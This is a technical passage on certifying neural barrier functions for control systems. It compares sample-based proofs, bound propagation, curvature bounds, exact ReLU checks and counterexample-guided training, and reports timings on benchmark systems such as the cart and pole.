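The layered checks took between 6 and 15 seconds. They took longer with more layers because the program finds the samples for each layer by drawing states from a larger region and discarding those outside the layer. The paper gives no time for the check with one spacing, so layering may not reduce the time as much as it reduces the number of samples. The proof also depends on L_f, which the method estimates from sampled pairs, and such an estimate can be too low.

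Layered sampling needs several times fewer samples, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose the certified set is a ball of radius 1 and h falls evenly from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. With γ = 0.01, a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the formula predicts a reduction by a factor of 12 with two state variables, close to the measured 10. The factor is 18 with six variables and never exceeds 21, however many variables there are. By comparison, halving η with six variables multiplies the number of samples by 64.

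### Learning where invariance has to hold

The definition at the start requires the derivative condition at every state of the domain. Invariance doesn't require it outside the certified set, and imposing it there can rule out functions that would have been safe to use. But nobody knows before training which states will be outside.

Strong and colleagues handle this by learning the barrier function together with a classifier. They divide the domain into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents, simplices) with the samples at the corners, and make h linear on each triangle. A ReLU network also computes a piecewise-linear function, but here the optimiser sets the values at the corners directly instead of adjusting weights. In the sign convention used here, every corner x of a triangle must satisfy

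h(x⁺) > s·h(x) + ℓ·L_f·d,

where ℓ bounds the slope of h, L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and d is the longest distance within the triangle. When the system has controls, d also includes the distance between the controls sampled at different corners. The multiplier s is at least zero, and the optimiser chooses one for each triangle.

The multipliers act as the classifier. Where h is positive at all corners, an s near zero requires little more than that the next state is also certified. Where h is negative at all corners, a large s makes the right-hand side so negative that the condition hardly restricts the system. Ideally, s would be zero inside the certified set and infinite outside, but the condition would then jump at the edge, and a sample on one side would give no information about states just across it. In the tests, s ranged from about 0.1 to 12.4 for a nonlinear system.

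The last term of the inequality is the margin, and each triangle has its own. Larger triangles need larger margins, so the designer can refine the mesh only where the margin is too large. The only advantage is that the margin is set locally. At a given sample density, it isn't necessarily smaller than in the ordinary proof, because d is twice the covering radius on a square grid cut into triangles.

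The problem isn't convex because the condition multiplies two unknowns, s and h. Strong and colleagues solve it as a sequence of convex problems. They first allow violations and reduce them until none is left, then enlarge the certified set while keeping every condition satisfied. For a linear system with a control input, the certified set came close to the largest possible one.

They argue that this takes fewer samples than a uniform covering, but their results don't show it. In one test, they began with a coarse grid and added samples where violations were worst, then along the edge of the certified set. That run used 453 samples, while a uniform grid for the same system used 441. All the tests have two state variables. Standard methods for dividing a space into simplices become difficult beyond six dimensions, although newer ones work in up to 17.

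### Bounds over whole regions

A sample gives the score at one state, and the Lipschitz constant then gives a worst-case bound on the score at nearby states. Linear bound propagation instead analyzes how the network behaves in a given region of states. It computes two linear functions, one that lies below the network's output throughout the region and one that lies above it.

The procedure goes through the network layer by layer. At each neuron, it finds the range of inputs that the region can produce and encloses the activation function between two straight lines over that range. For tanh on the interval from 0 to 1, the line through the endpoints lies below the curve and the tangent at the midpoint lies above it. These two lines are at most 0.094 apart, and the corresponding lines on the interval from 0 to 0.5 are at most 0.018 apart. Halving the interval here makes the enclosure about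 five times as tight, whereas halving η in the bound L·η only halves the margin.

In *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) applied this to systems that move in steps under random noise. They also used the bounds during training, so the loss penalised regions instead of single states. Using a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, they certified a safety probability of 87 per cent for a vehicle model. Sum-of-squares methods either certified 0 per cent for the same model or needed more computing power than was available.

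In continuous time, the derivative condition also contains the gradient of h. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) extends the method to bound this gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, and each matrix depends on the state. The paper bounds products of uncertain numbers with a McCormick relaxation. For two such numbers p and q, (p − p_min)·(q − q_min) cannot be negative, and multiplying this out gives a lower bound on pq that is linear in p and q. The paper also bounds the dynamics between linear functions, using a Taylor expansion with a bound on its remainder, and then bounds the product of the gradient and the dynamics in the same way.

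The result is a linear lower bound on the left-hand side of the derivative condition. Its minimum over a triangle or simplex lies at a corner, so checking the whole region takes only a few evaluations. If the bounds prove the conditions, the region is finished. If the opposite bounds prove a violation, h is not valid and the method returns a state where h fails. If the bounds prove neither, the method splits the region along its longest edge and tries again on both halves.

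Vertovec and colleagues tested this on six systems with two to four state variables, and all the networks passed. The fastest check took 1.7 seconds and examined 1,432 regions. The slowest took 36 minutes and examined about three million, although its network had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds. A logical solver called dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two networks that bound propagation checked in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, and it timed out on two others. Both methods ran on the same desktop computer with a modest 6 GB graphics card.

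The check covers only states inside the chosen domain, so the certified set must not reach the domain's edge anywhere the system could leave. In the cart-and-pole test, only the cart's position determines whether a state is unsafe. Neither of the two conditions checked requires h to be negative at the limits on the cart's speed or the pole's angle. A designer would have to check those edges separately.

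Wei and colleagues bound their scores over boxes in a different way, by expanding around the centre. Take a box in one variable that extends 0.05 to either side of its centre, and a score with Lipschitz constant 2. The ordinary bound requires the score at the centre to be at most −0.1. If the slope at the centre is only 0.4 and the second derivative never exceeds 5, the score can rise by at most

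0.4 × 0.05 + ½ × 5 × 0.05² ≈ 0.026.

A margin of 0.026 is therefore enough, about a quarter of what the Lipschitz bound requires. This smaller margin is possible because the network is built to limit its curvature.

The next table gives the time to check that V falls, for networks with one hidden layer. This was the slowest of their conditions to verify.

| System | State variables | Box method | dReal |
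|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 16 min in two trials, over 1 h in two |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | 1.8 min in one trial, over 1 h in three |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 s | over 4 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.4 min | over 6 h |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | over 12 h |

The box method ran on a fast graphics card, while dReal uses only the processor. Without the graphics card, the box method still finished the cart and pole in 89 seconds, but the quadrotor took almost two hours and the arm more than twelve. Deeper networks also take longer: the cart and pole took 29 seconds with two hidden layers and 78 with three. Region methods make proofs practical for larger networks, but the number of boxes again limits them when there are eight state variables.

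### Exact checks for piecewise-linear networks

The sample-based proof fails for ReLU networks because their gradient jumps at creases. Between creases, however, h is a linear function with a constant gradient, and an exact check can compute both directly from the weights. The check therefore doesn't need a bound on the network, or a margin to cover a loose bound.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) checks the derivative condition only on the boundary of the certified set, where h = 0, which is enough for invariance by Nagumo's theorem. Within each linear piece, the boundary is flat and the gradient of h is fixed, so the remaining difficulty comes from the dynamics. The check must show that at every boundary state in the piece, some allowed control keeps h from falling. At a crease, where several pieces meet, some allowed control must move the system into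 one of them without lowering h in that piece.

The amount of computation depends on how many pieces the boundary crosses. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, one for each on-off pattern, although far fewer occur in practice. *SEEV* (2024) adds a term to the training loss that discourages the boundary from crossing many pieces. It then finds the pieces the boundary still crosses by starting from one of them and moving to its neighbours, without listing the pieces elsewhere.

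A designer who relies on Lipschitz constants wants a smooth network with little curvature. An exact check instead calls for a function with few creases near its edge, and that function can be as steep as necessary.

### What the margin still does

Bound propagation usually can't accept a function whose worst score is zero, though an exact check can. If the bound on a region is too high by e, the region passes only if its true worst score is −e or lower. Splitting the region reduces e but may never make it exactly zero, so the method can keep splitting indefinitely on a valid function whose score is zero at some state. Vertovec and colleagues found that the mesh became finest where h or the derivative condition was close to zero.

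A smaller margin requires more splitting. With an ordinary Lipschitz bound, e is proportional to the width of the box, so halving the margin requires boxes half as wide and, in the worst case, 2ⁿ times as many. With the curvature bound, e can shrink with the square of the width, so the number of boxes grows by a factor of only 2^(n/2). For six state variables, these factors are 64 and 8. The complexity bounds of Wei and colleagues have the same exponents, with their tolerance in place of the margin.

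Their algorithm reports success if its upper and lower bounds on the smallest slack are within the tolerance of each other and the upper bound is not negative. The true smallest slack could then be negative by as much as the tolerance. A designer who wants a strict proof can add an extra margin equal to the tolerance to the inequality that the algorithm checks.

For systems with random noise, loose bounds can weaken the guarantee without making the proof fail. Mathiesen and colleagues use a function that is at least 1 on the unsafe states, at most p on the starting states, and grows on average by at most β per step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most p + βT. Looser bounds raise p and β, which lowers the certified probability of safety. Raising β by 0.001 lowers it by ten percentage points over 100 steps.

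The training loss of Vertovec and colleagues has explicit margins for the safe and unsafe states, but none for the derivative condition. However, the penalty for that condition is a smoothed version of max(0, q), so it keeps pushing the score q down even after q reaches zero. The push has half its full strength at zero and about 8 per cent at −0.5. This acts much like a small margin with no fixed size.

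Model error needs a margin even if the check is exact. A proof over regions covers every state, but only for the equations that the designer supplied, and splitting the regions further does not make those equations more accurate. Wei and colleagues therefore build the worst-case error into the condition that they train on and verify, using a bound that may vary with the state. They stress that the guarantee is only as strong as the error bound. If the bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee also holds with 95 per cent confidence.

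### Training on counterexamples

When a check finds a violation, a designer can add the failing state to the training set and retrain without raising the margin. Raising the margin would make the conditions stricter at every sample because of a failure at one state.

In the corridor, with a margin of 0.04 and a slope of 2, h could dip below zero from 0.07 to 0.13, between the safe samples at 0.05 and 0.15. Adding a sample at 0.10 leaves two possible dips, each only a centimetre wide, and adding two more at 0.075 and 0.125 removes both. With these three extra samples, h still has to reach only 0.04 at the safe samples, whereas ruling out the dip without them would require a margin of 0.1 throughout the corridor.

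Most of the methods above can supply such states. Bound propagation returns a state where h provably fails. The layered sampling method returns the sample that failed its check, and *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* proposes adding it to the data and restarting the optimiser from the previous network. If a region fails only because its bounds are loose, h may be valid there. Training on that region adds a local margin that h might not need, so it is better to split the region first.

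Retraining can also create new violations elsewhere, because the same weights determine h at all states. The designer has to repeat the whole check after every round, and in general nothing guarantees that the rounds will end. Qin and colleagues' almost-barrier functions still had leaks after hundreds of rounds. *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (2024) uses a convex barrier function with several components to guarantee that the rounds end. But its method has to solve a global optimisation problem in every round, and it can succeed only if a barrier function of that form exists.

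Training on counterexamples works better with a small margin. Without one, training can stop as soon as the score at a new counterexample reaches zero, and the next check may find a violation a short distance away. Meeting a margin of γ at a counterexample rules out violations within a distance γ/L of it, so the next counterexample must be farther away. A bounded domain can hold only finitely many states separated by that distance, so the process must end if L stays below a fixed limit and every round meets the margin at all the states collected so far. The limit on L also prevents the optimiser from meeting the margin by scaling h up. A smaller margin lets the function keep more of the safe set, but the number of rounds may grow as fast as the number of samples in a full covering.
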